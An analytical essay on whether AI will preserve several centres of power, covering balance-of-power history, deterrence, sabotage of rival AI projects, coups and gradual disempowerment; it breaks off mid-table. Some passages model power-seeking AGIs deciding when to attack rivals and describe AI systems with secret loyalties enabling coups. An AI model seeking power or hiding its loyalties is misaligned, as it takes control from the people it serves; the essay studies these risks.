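The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave this idea its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states, so each must look after its own survival. If one grows much stronger than the others, it threatens them, whatever its current intentions. The others can ally against it or strengthen themselves, for instance by copying its weapons and institutions. Waltz expected these responses to restore a balance sooner or later, even if no state wanted balance for its own sake.

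Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's military power and three weaker states have 20% each. Together, the three outmatch the leader by 60 to 40. If the leader fights them one at a time, it has a 40 to 20 advantage in the first war, and it will have 60% afterwards if it absorbs what it conquers. The weaker states therefore have good reason to combine early. But if one of them joins the leader in return for a share of the winnings, the leader's side has the 60 to 40 advantage.

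This kind of balance is multipolar but not necessarily polycentric, because it doesn't require shared rules. It could still preserve several centres of power long enough for them to agree on some rules.

### How often did balancing work?

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, and most of the evidence for it came from there too. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from other places and periods. They cover the ancient Middle East, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States, Mesoamerica before Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

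Again and again, a single power came to dominate its region, as Assyria did in the Middle East, Magadha in northern India, Qin in China and Rome around the Mediterranean. The Greek cities that repelled Persia's invasion were a partial exception. An article from the same project, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), concludes that the findings contradict any theory in which state systems tend towards balance.

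The choice of cases may exaggerate this, because great empires leave more records and attract more historians than long stalemates do. But a few clear failures are enough to refute a theory that is supposed to hold everywhere, and Kaufman and colleagues describe several reasons why balancing fails:

- States far from the danger leave the fighting to those nearby, who may surrender on mild terms if nobody helps them.
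- A rising power can buy off members of a coalition one by one, or bribe officials and play factions against each other within a single state.
- States may not know whom to fear. Those that help to bring down an old empire sometimes clear the way for a new one.
- Reforms that would strengthen a state often hurt powerful people inside it, who block them.

States that could govern what they conquered also found it easier to become dominant. If a conqueror can tax a new province efficiently, each conquest helps pay for the next. AI could matter as much for governing as for fighting, because a central government that can handle far more local knowledge could also control far more territory.

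New powers have sometimes saved a balance of power. Russia and later the United States entered the European system from its edges and helped stop states at its centre from dominating it. The present system already covers the whole world, so no outside country is left to join it.

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon also rejects the idea that balance is normal in international relations. He allows in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), on the blog Duck of Minerva, that a weaker theory may survive. States do worry about relative power and often act on that worry, but this doesn't mean they will succeed. This weaker theory seems the right one to apply to AI. We should expect governments to resist a country that is pulling far ahead, but we should not assume they will act in time or together.

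### Divided Europe and unified China

Rome ruled most of Europe's people for centuries, and no later power did so. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's long political division after Rome helped it grow rich, because no ruler could suppress an innovation everywhere and military competition pushed states to reform. China also broke apart often, but it kept reuniting. Europe is an encouraging precedent if alliances among rivals explain the difference, but geography might explain it instead.

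*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests the geographical explanation by simulation. The model divides the world into 65,641 hexagonal cells, each starting as an independent state in 1000 BC. Every five years, conflicts break out, more often over fertile land. The side with more resources is more likely to win and annex a cell, but mountains, extreme temperatures and sea crossings make conquest harder. On very rugged ground, a war between equally matched states ends in stalemate two times out of three. Cells on a border can also break away, especially from large states with long frontiers.

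The researchers ran the simulation 30 times. On average, China's Herfindahl index, measured by area, passed 0.5 around AD 500 and was close to 1 by 1500. Europe's was still only about 0.2, equivalent to five states of equal area. The researchers then changed the geography to see what caused the difference.

| Change to the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | China unifies, Europe stays divided |
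| All land equally fertile | Almost the same |
| No barriers to conquest | Europe unifies too, a few centuries after China |
| No barriers, and all land equally fertile | The two unify at a similar pace |

China is more mountainous than Europe, but its mountains lie mainly in the south and west, away from the large fertile plain in the north. Europe's mountains separate several regions that could each support a sizeable state.

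Europe stays divided in the simulation even though its states never form alliances. Mountains and seas could therefore have produced much the same map without any diplomacy, so Europe's real history is weaker evidence for balancing than it seems.

Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their own cases. The Medes united mountainous Iran, and city-states on the flat plains of Mesopotamia resisted empires about as well as those in mountainous Greece. A few exceptions do not refute an average over many simulated histories, but they suggest that the effect of terrain depends on technology. For example, the sea hindered Persia's armies but later made it easier for Rome to move its own.

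Mountains and seas still slow armies, but missiles and computer attacks cross them easily. In the simulation without these barriers, an empire from eastern Europe conquers the west. This is only a rough guide to what might happen if nothing replaced the barriers, because the simulated rulers fight over farmland and have no nuclear weapons. A weak state's safety now depends less on its location than on whether an attacker could succeed without suffering losses it would not accept.

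### Why a declining power might attack first

Balancing can also fail by starting a war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how two states can fight even when they know of a peaceful deal that would leave both better off. They can fight because a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to honour the deal later.

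Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 every year, such as the income from a region. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and the winner would keep the whole prize for good. War costs the declining state c. If it stays at peace, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize this year, and from next year it will get only a share q. It values each year at a fraction δ of the year before. Its choices are then worth:

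- fighting now: p/(1−δ) − c
- staying at peace: 1 + δq/(1−δ)

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 1, fighting is worth 5 to the declining state. If q is 0.5, peace is worth 5.5, so the state accepts it. If q is 0.2, peace is worth 2.8, so the state fights.

War in the second case is wasteful. If the rising state kept a promise to give the declining state half the prize in all later years, the declining state would get 5.5 and the rising state 4.5. War would leave them with 5 and 3 respectively, after each lost 1 from the fighting. The rising state would gladly make this promise today, but no court could stop it from taking 80% of the prize once it was stronger.

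The future share q depends on how fast power is shifting. Say the declining state's chance of winning drops from 60% to 30% within a year and stays there. Fighting would then be worth only 2 to that state, so an offer of 0.2 a year would be enough to keep it from fighting. To prevent a war before the drop, the rising state would have to hand over 3.2 in a single year, but the prize is worth only 1 a year. If the same drop took ten years, at three percentage points a year, the rising state could prevent war every year without giving up more than 77% of that year's prize.

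A slow shift in power leaves rivals room to bargain that a fast one removes. American power overtook Britain's over decades, and Britain did not attack the United States. Fast AI progress could compress a similar shift into a few years, especially if the leader's advantages compound.

One remedy is for the leader to share the technology itself. This limits how far its rival's strength falls, so the rival doesn't have to rely on a promise.

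The example also assumes that both states know the numbers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greater danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. She concludes that faster, more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, replies in the same collection that speed is the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. The commitment problem gives Brundage some support, because even with perfect information, a fast enough shift in power leads to war.

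### When does investment favour defence?

A weak state's prospects also depend on whether attack is easier than defence, and this can change as both sides spend more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe proposed in 2019 that extra investment may help the attacker at first and the defender later. In a draft paper on the EA Forum, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply this idea to computer security, where an attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side has searched only a little, they have probably found different flaws, so the attacker probably has one it can use.

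For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides find the same number at random, and the defender fixes all those it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

AI that searches software thoroughly could thus make attacks much easier for a while and then much harder. The later stage is less certain, because an attacker may need only one remaining flaw, defenders must patch every affected machine after finding a flaw, and each new version of a program can introduce more flaws.

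The table also assigns both sides equal resources. If an attacker with more resources finds 99 flaws and the defender finds only 50, the attacker can still use about 50. Small states would therefore need access to tools nearly as good as the leader's, or suppliers who secured the software before selling it to them.

### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons protect a state that would lose a conventional war, because retaliation would harm the attacker more than it could gain. This works only if some weapons would survive a first strike. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, there is still an 87% chance that at least one survives. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, the chance that at least one survives is 18%.

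Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence. An attacker could not rehearse a strike to disable a rival's nuclear weapons under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. He is equally sceptical about a perfect missile defence. If he is right, even a country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

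The strongest reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion is that warheads may not fail independently. If one attack on a command system could disable every warhead at once, having many of them would offer little protection. His countermeasures are largely meant to prevent this, but they have to work against methods that nobody has yet seen.

Deterrence could also fail even if the weapons remained safe. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its missiles would soon be useless might attack while it could still use them, for the same reason as the declining state in the example above.

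Nuclear deterrence protects only the nine states that have nuclear weapons and the allies that can count on their help. It also works poorly against small losses of independence, because a government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over a rival's growing control of its software or markets.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They could start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Since every state expects this, none makes an all-out bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the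 major powers are already in roughly this situation, and want to make it more stable.

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop the dangerous system from being finished. In the commitment problem, sabotage is a way to keep q from falling, and it should be much less destructive than war.

Rivals can keep one another in check only if they can see what they need to stop. Large data centres are hard to hide, but training most of Anthropic's 2026 models took only a small part of the company's computing power. A dangerous project might look like ordinary commercial work from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, raise a similar difficulty for arms control. Because civilian and military AI are often identical, they write, inspectors would have to look into a country's economic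 and military secrets.

MAIM relies partly on espionage, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI companies are fairly easy to spy on. That may be true now, but the companies have other good reasons to improve their security, such as preventing criminals from stealing their models. Better security would also make it harder for a rival government to tell whether it should be alarmed. Mueller lists hiding and hardening AGI facilities among the ways a state could discourage attacks, which suggests that leaders would try to escape MAIM rather than accept it.

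The threshold for acting is also unclear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most concerned about AI that improves itself with little human help. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave different accounts in 2026 of whether AI was speeding up their research, and a foreign government would know less than either company. Waiting for proof might leave it too late to act, but acting too early would mean attacking an ordinary industry.

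A vague threshold can still deter, since a leader that does not know how far it can go may stop well short. Governments have long left their nuclear thresholds vague for this reason. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear use is an obvious event, while AI development advances a little every week. A rival might tolerate each small step and never find a natural point to act.

Sabotage could also escalate. A nuclear-armed state might treat a strike on a data centre like any other attack on its territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states reduce this danger by making clear in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities. Mueller notes that covert sabotage, though it seems safer, is hard to attribute, which weakens any threat to retaliate. A government could also mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent state.

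Even successful sabotage would mostly just delay a project. The engineers would still know what they had learned, and someone may have copies of the model. The attacker would have to strike again whenever the project recovered. MAIM is therefore more plausible as a reason for caution over a few years than as a permanent system. Even if it became permanent, the resulting order would not be polycentric.

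### Rival AI systems

If AI systems come to act for themselves, the rivals may no longer be governments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AGIs that both seek power. The first one attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how long after the first AGI the second one appears. The time that an AGI needs to become capable of attacking or defending drops out, provided it is the same for both.

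| Lag (days) | Attack (days) | Defence (days) | Chance that only one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

These averages allow for a few days' uncertainty in each of the times. In the model, the attacker has the advantage because the defender starts late and also needs time to prepare. If a second AGI arrived 90 days after the first, about the lag of the best open-weight models today, and needed 30 days to prepare a defence, it would survive only if an attack took more than 120 days.

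Slowing both attack and defence can help the defender. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the defender starts 51 days after the attacker. The attacker wins by one day. If scarce resources made attack and defence each take 50% longer but the lag stayed the same, the attack would take 150 days and the defender would be ready on day 126.

A cautious AGI might hold back even when it would probably win. If it values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 0, it will attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If others would respond to a failed attack by cutting off trade or striking back, lowering its value to −10, the chance must exceed 80%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect failure to be worse for the attacker when there are more AGIs to punish it, and when AGIs differ enough to gain from trading with one another.

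Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several AGIs would probably be safer for people than one. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single AGI probably won't share them, but about a tenth of a large population will. That tenth might be able to bargain on humanity's behalf. The argument is weaker if developers train their systems in similar ways, since the systems could then all have the same fault. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AGIs.

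If there are only two AGIs, the weaker one has no allies to join against the stronger. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects there to be many AGIs and thinks they would form coalitions against any that threatened to dominate. Millidge also doubts that one system could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest behind, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading competitors are close together. The narrow gaps between competitors in 2026 fit this view. The coalition argument is weaker, because it applies Waltz's balance-of-power theory to machines, and that theory has a poor record of predicting how states behave.

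AIs might be better than states were at balancing against a would-be hegemon. They could form a coalition in hours, and if they could prove to one another what they would do, none would have to fear that its allies would fail to join the fight. But the would-be hegemon could use the same kind of proof to promise its accomplices a permanent share of the winnings. Qin's allies had good reason to suspect that Qin would conquer them next. An AI that could verify the hegemon's promise would have no such reason, so it might be more willing to join the strongest side. More credible commitments would make every coalition easier to form, and Millidge gives no clear reason to expect that defensive coalitions will benefit more than aggressive ones.

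Millidge shares Bostrom's worry that competition among many AIs could erode what people value. The outcome may depend on whether cyberwarfare favours attack or defence, which is also the main uncertainty in the two-AGI model.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers have so far shown some restraint towards each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

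The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that the written statements released after the talks did not include it.

The incident channel may be the most useful result, because it lets a government ask whether a failure at a data centre was an accident before deciding it was sabotage. A rule about human involvement could prevent some mistakes in a crisis, but neither side could easily check whether the other was following it.

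The talks are weaker evidence that the two countries can manage a large shift in power. The reported terms neither limit how fast either side develops AI nor set rules on sabotage. One country could pull steadily ahead without either government breaking the promises they have described.

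## Can divided government last when rulers need fewer people?

Even if no country dominates the rest, one person or group could come to dominate a country. Constitutions try to prevent this by dividing authority among courts, legislatures, provinces and agencies. Few of these bodies could stop a ruler by force, so their ability to restrain one depends largely on the ruler needing other people to carry out orders and pay for them. AI could make many of those people unnecessary.

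### Why rulers need people

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, 190 legislators entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. The vote was legally binding, but the troops could have prevented it. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and the Constitutional Court later said their passivity, along with resistance by citizens, helped the Assembly vote in time.

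Suppose an illegal order needs the work of 100 officials, any of whom could stop it, and each has a 2% chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is 13%. If AI does the work of 90 of them and never refuses, the chance rises to 82%. In practice a ruler can often replace an official who refuses, so one refusal may achieve little. But officials are also encouraged by each other's refusals, since a soldier who sees others refuse takes less risk by joining them.

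Coups often fail for this reason. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that the result depends mainly on what officers expect one another to do, because most of them would rather join the winning side than fight other soldiers.

Ordinary people can withdraw their cooperation too. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Movements with better prospects may have been more likely to stay peaceful, so the comparison could exaggerate the advantage of nonviolence. Still, because unarmed crowds can't defeat an army, they tend to win when enough people stop work or change sides.

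Rulers also need money. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then had to recall it in 1640 to pay for a war against the Scots. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence may have done more than elections to keep states responsive. A state that needs skilled workers, willing soldiers and honest taxpayers has reason to educate people and give them political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, have less reason.

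The evidence from oil is mixed, however. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. A government that no longer needs its taxpayers has one less reason to share power, but institutions that already work may survive this change.

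### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

AI could make it harder for officials to resist orders even before it can replace them. An American president cannot monitor the daily work of roughly two million civilian employees, so officials have some freedom to delay or soften an order. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that such human limits constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power, and that AI removes them. AI could compare each official's decisions with the president's wishes and report every difference. Once AI could also do the officials' jobs, the president could dismiss anyone who resisted and still get the work done.

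Strikes and tax revolts would also lose force because governments would depend less on workers' taxes and labour. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers' wages and spending. A strike that halves that revenue costs the government 40% of its total. If AI companies supplied 80% and workers only 20%, the same strike would cost it 10%. Strikes would also do less to stop ports, power stations and hospitals if machines ran them.

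Even if the government shared its new wealth generously, people's bargaining position would weaken. Unlike taxpayers, people who live on state payments cannot threaten to withhold something the state needs, and the state can threaten to withhold their payments. The farmers at the tail of the Nepalese canals were in a similar position after permanent headworks made their labour unnecessary, although they kept their formal rights.

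Citizens would have AI too. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) expects agents to help people check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, but he also describes a darker scenario of mass surveillance. Better-informed voters could remove a bad government more easily while elections still decided who governs, but they would be no better able to stop a government that ignored the result.

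### The engineers who remain

Some governments already want to use AI to do officials' work. The United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years, and a Russian minister has said that AI could replace half of his country's officials. Dictators have a particular reason to want this. Capable subordinates can organise a coup, so dictators often choose loyal but mediocre ones and govern badly as a result. AI seems to offer competence without that risk.

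Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that AI can free rulers from depending on other people. Drawing on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, he argues that a ruler who replaces thousands of officials will depend instead on a few engineers, whose work the ruler cannot judge. The engineers could delay a warning or change whom the system flags. Russia's government seems to recognise how hard such people are to replace. When IT specialists began leaving in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and exemptions from conscription.

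Officials can also resist being watched. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

Dependence on engineers limits a ruler, but much less than the older checks did. A few dozen people are easier to bribe or guard than an army, and if they turn on the ruler, they may hand power to a rival. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so even this group could shrink. Gunitsky himself expects AI systems to need human maintenance only "for the foreseeable future".

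### Coups that need few accomplices

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies three ways such systems could make a coup easier:

- Institutions could employ AI workers that are loyal to their leader and not to the law. The leader would then face no refusals.
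- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Officials might then adopt them for the army or the civil service in the belief that they would obey the constitution.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, leaving the other branches of government with nothing to match them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies would be at risk. Rich democracies have had very few coups, perhaps because officers there expect almost nobody to join one. But someone with a loyal AI workforce would not need many people to join.

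The first two routes depend on institutions handing important work to AI before anyone can verify whom it obeys. A legislature could prevent much of the danger by refusing to fund automated forces until it could verify whom they obey. But military competition would pressure it to fund them sooner, because a country that waited might fall behind.

Courts, auditors and legislatures might also fail at the same time. Rost (2026) examines a hypothetical superintelligent authority in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* and finds that checks which normally work separately would weaken together, since they all rely on people's ability to understand what the authority is doing. The same could happen with a human ruler. If a judge, an auditor and a parliamentary committee can each follow the government's decisions only with the help of the government's own AI, all three depend on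 the same source of information.

Power could become concentrated without anyone openly breaking the law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Hadshar described a future United States in which elections continue and candidates compete to offer voters material benefits. Most people are getting richer and see little to complain about, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads.

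### How likely is rule by a few?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 and posted on the forum LessWrong by nonplus (2026), gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. More than half of that risk involves heads of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by company heads alone account for only about 8%, mainly because a government can notice when one of its companies is gaining too much power and step in.

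The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. If the first condition had a 60% chance of being met, and the second a 50% chance given the first, the probability of this outcome would be about 7%. This excludes futures in which AI systems themselves take control.

Both estimates are largely personal judgement. The essay combines gut estimates of the totals with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the resulting ranges are wide. The added detail makes the reasoning easier to criticise but not necessarily more accurate. For example, if a route requires four steps, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it, the route has a 13% chance. If each step has a 70% chance, the route has a 24% chance, and few people could say with confidence which input is right.

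The ranking of the routes is more useful than the totals because others can check the reason behind it. If governments proved unable to monitor or stop AI companies, the 8% would be too low.

### Many centres that need nobody

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. In their account, many firms, states and cultural institutions survive, but AI does so much of the work that none of them still depends on people.

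The process starts with ordinary competition. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Wages make up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks while the economy as a whole becomes worse at meeting human needs.

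One might expect the institutions that stay healthy to correct the others. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it:

- Influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies used their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes.
- A remedy may only move the problem. If the state supports people whom AI has put out of work, it protects their incomes but gains power over them.
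- Every institution faces the same incentive to replace people, so they may all weaken together.

In the milder outcome, people are rich and safe but have little say. They still vote, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford to live.

This would be a failure even though power had not been centralized. It could even pass most tests of whether a polycentric order has survived, which a successful coup would not.

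| Test | After an AI-enabled coup | After gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Courts and provinces cannot refuse the ruler | Centres can still refuse one another |
| Exit or appeal | Appeals lead back to the ruler | People can move or appeal, but no centre needs them |
| No abolition | The ruler can abolish other centres | No centre can abolish the rest |
| Recovery | The ruler can prevent it | Centres recover from shocks, but human influence may not |

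The tests mostly concern relations between centres, so they miss the problem of rulers needing fewer people. Aligica and Tarko's conditions for a polycentric order are more relevant, since one requires that the people under the rules see some use in following them. An order could meet that condition for AI systems but not for human beings.

The two dangers also call for partly opposite remedies. More independent centres of power make a coup harder, but more competition between them gives each a stronger reason to replace people. Rivals would need to agree to hold back, which is the coordination problem that leads Bostrom to favour a singleton.

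Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume technological progress continues while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because workers who are losing their jobs could still vote to slow the technology while they have influence. The scenario is most plausible if prosperity hides people's loss of power until late, or if each country fears that slowing down would only help its rivals.

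### Do democracies recover from attacks on their checks?

Elected leaders who want more power usually weaken courts, the press and election authorities step by step. Researchers at the V-Dem project, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions, have recorded these declines in the Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset.

*How democracies prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese, Amanda Edgell and colleagues, examines democracies since 1900. They were good at avoiding sustained declines, but only about one in five avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. After 1993 there were 59 such declines, and 36 democracies broke down. Countries with strong judicial limits on the executive and a longer record of strong democratic institutions did better. Wealthier democracies were more likely to avoid a decline, but no more likely to survive one that had begun.

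*When autocratization is reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord, Fabio Angiolillo and colleagues, is more encouraging. Between 1900 and 2023, 52% of declines in democracy turned into recoveries, and over the last 30 years the figure was 73%. About 90% of the recoveries restored democracy to at least its earlier level. The two studies are compatible because the second also covers declines in countries that were already autocracies, and counts countries that lost their democracy and later regained it as recoveries. On this evidence, democracies are much better at recovering from a decline than at stopping one once it has started.

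Expert ratings may be too gloomy. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) used more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide democratic decline. Their finding would make recent democracies look sturdier, but the more basic problem is that all these rates come from governments that needed people. In Zambia, President Edgar Lungu lost the 2021 election after years of pressure on the opposition, and he left office. A president with a loyal automated police force would have had less reason to leave.

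The finding about courts may apply here better than the recovery rates do. A strong court could stop a leader from acquiring such a force while the leader still needed officials who obey judges. A 73% chance of recovering later offers little reassurance if protection has to come that early.

Federalism can sometimes help divided government last. In 2020 Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the power of states and cities to impose pandemic restrictions that President Jair Bolsonaro opposed. But federalism did not prevent Vladimir Putin from ending the direct election of Russia's regional governors in 2004. In Venezuela, after an opponent of Hugo Chávez was elected mayor of greater Caracas, the government gave most of the office's money and powers to an official it appointed. Federalism can also protect local governments that undermine democracy. Jacob Grumbach's *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*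 (2022) rated American states on 51 indicators from 2000 to 2018 and found that democratic performance fell sharply in states under Republican control.

A province is a strong check on the central government only if it has its own revenue, police and elections, and if the courts protect them. AI could weaken even a well-protected province by letting the central government run local services without local staff. The central government would then have less to lose from a confrontation.

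### Who controlled Anthropic in June 2026?

If AI takes over work that soldiers and officials do now, some of their power to refuse will pass to the companies that supply the AI. Anthropic used that power early in 2026 when it refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American firm, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

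Anthropic had less choice in June. An executive order had just set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the company could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models off for everyone. The shutdown took one day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

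The legal basis was doubtful. Lawfare reported that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export law a strained fit, partly because the category that would have covered model weights belonged to a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had dropped. The company complied anyway, before any court had ruled on the order.

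Commentators with different politics drew similar conclusions. The R Street Institute said the directive was the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress described an emerging de facto licensing system that was voluntary "in name only".

Anthropic could refuse the government as a customer in February and accept the consequences, but it could not refuse the government as a regulator. Going to court was too slow to help, since the company's challenge to the supply-chain label was already three months old when the new order arrived. The controls ended because the department that had imposed them changed its mind, without Congress or a court forcing it to.

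This fits the claim that a government can stop a company from becoming too powerful, but it is one case, and the company did not resist. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) worries about a later stage, when armies depend on AI for defence and one company may be far ahead of the others. A government might then be unable to shut the company down without disarming itself.

The same power makes the route through a head of government more plausible, because a president who can decide which models may run can reward a developer that cooperates and punish one that does not. Just Security said it was unclear why the order singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about a link to the dispute in February.

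Foreign governments had even less protection, because they had no standing in the decision. The Emirates' flagship data centre will run under OpenAI and Oracle, so Washington could interrupt much of what the country plans to automate. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the lesson for customers abroad is not to build their future on American AI. They can use open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely, if they accept being a few months behind.

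By the autumn the administration had moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Within four months, Trump had presided over both a compulsory shutdown and a promise of self-regulation, and neither had needed a vote in Congress.

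## Do AI agents form and keep several centres of authority?

If AI agents take over work from officials, some may run centres of authority themselves. An agent might manage a city's budget, or decide which of a hundred other agents gets computing time. Researchers have begun to test whether such agents form several centres without being told to, and whether a group of agents does better with many centres or one.

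### How large can an accountable group be?

Joining a larger group lets people share costs, but losing one member matters less to a leader who has many. *The Delegation Dilemma* models this conflict. Each agent can stay independent or hand its decisions to another agent, called the centre. Each group has a fixed cost of 1 per round, which its members, including the centre, split equally. An independent agent bears the whole cost. Members other than the centre also lose 0.6 per round by giving up control.

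In a group of two, a member bears 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round, which is worse than staying independent. In a group of three, it bears 0.33 + 0.6 = 0.93, so three is the smallest group worth joining.

A centre can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from it every round, and the member cannot leave until a five-round lock-in ends. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, so the centre expects to gain about 1.96 over the five rounds.

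When the member leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), where m is the size of the group. This increase of 1/(m(m − 1)) per round is assumed to last for the rest of the game. The expected loss over all later rounds, allowing for the chance that the game ends, is about 95.1/(m(m − 1)).

| Group size | Member's cost per round if not exploited | Centre's gain from exploiting one member | Centre's loss after that member leaves |
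|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.5 |
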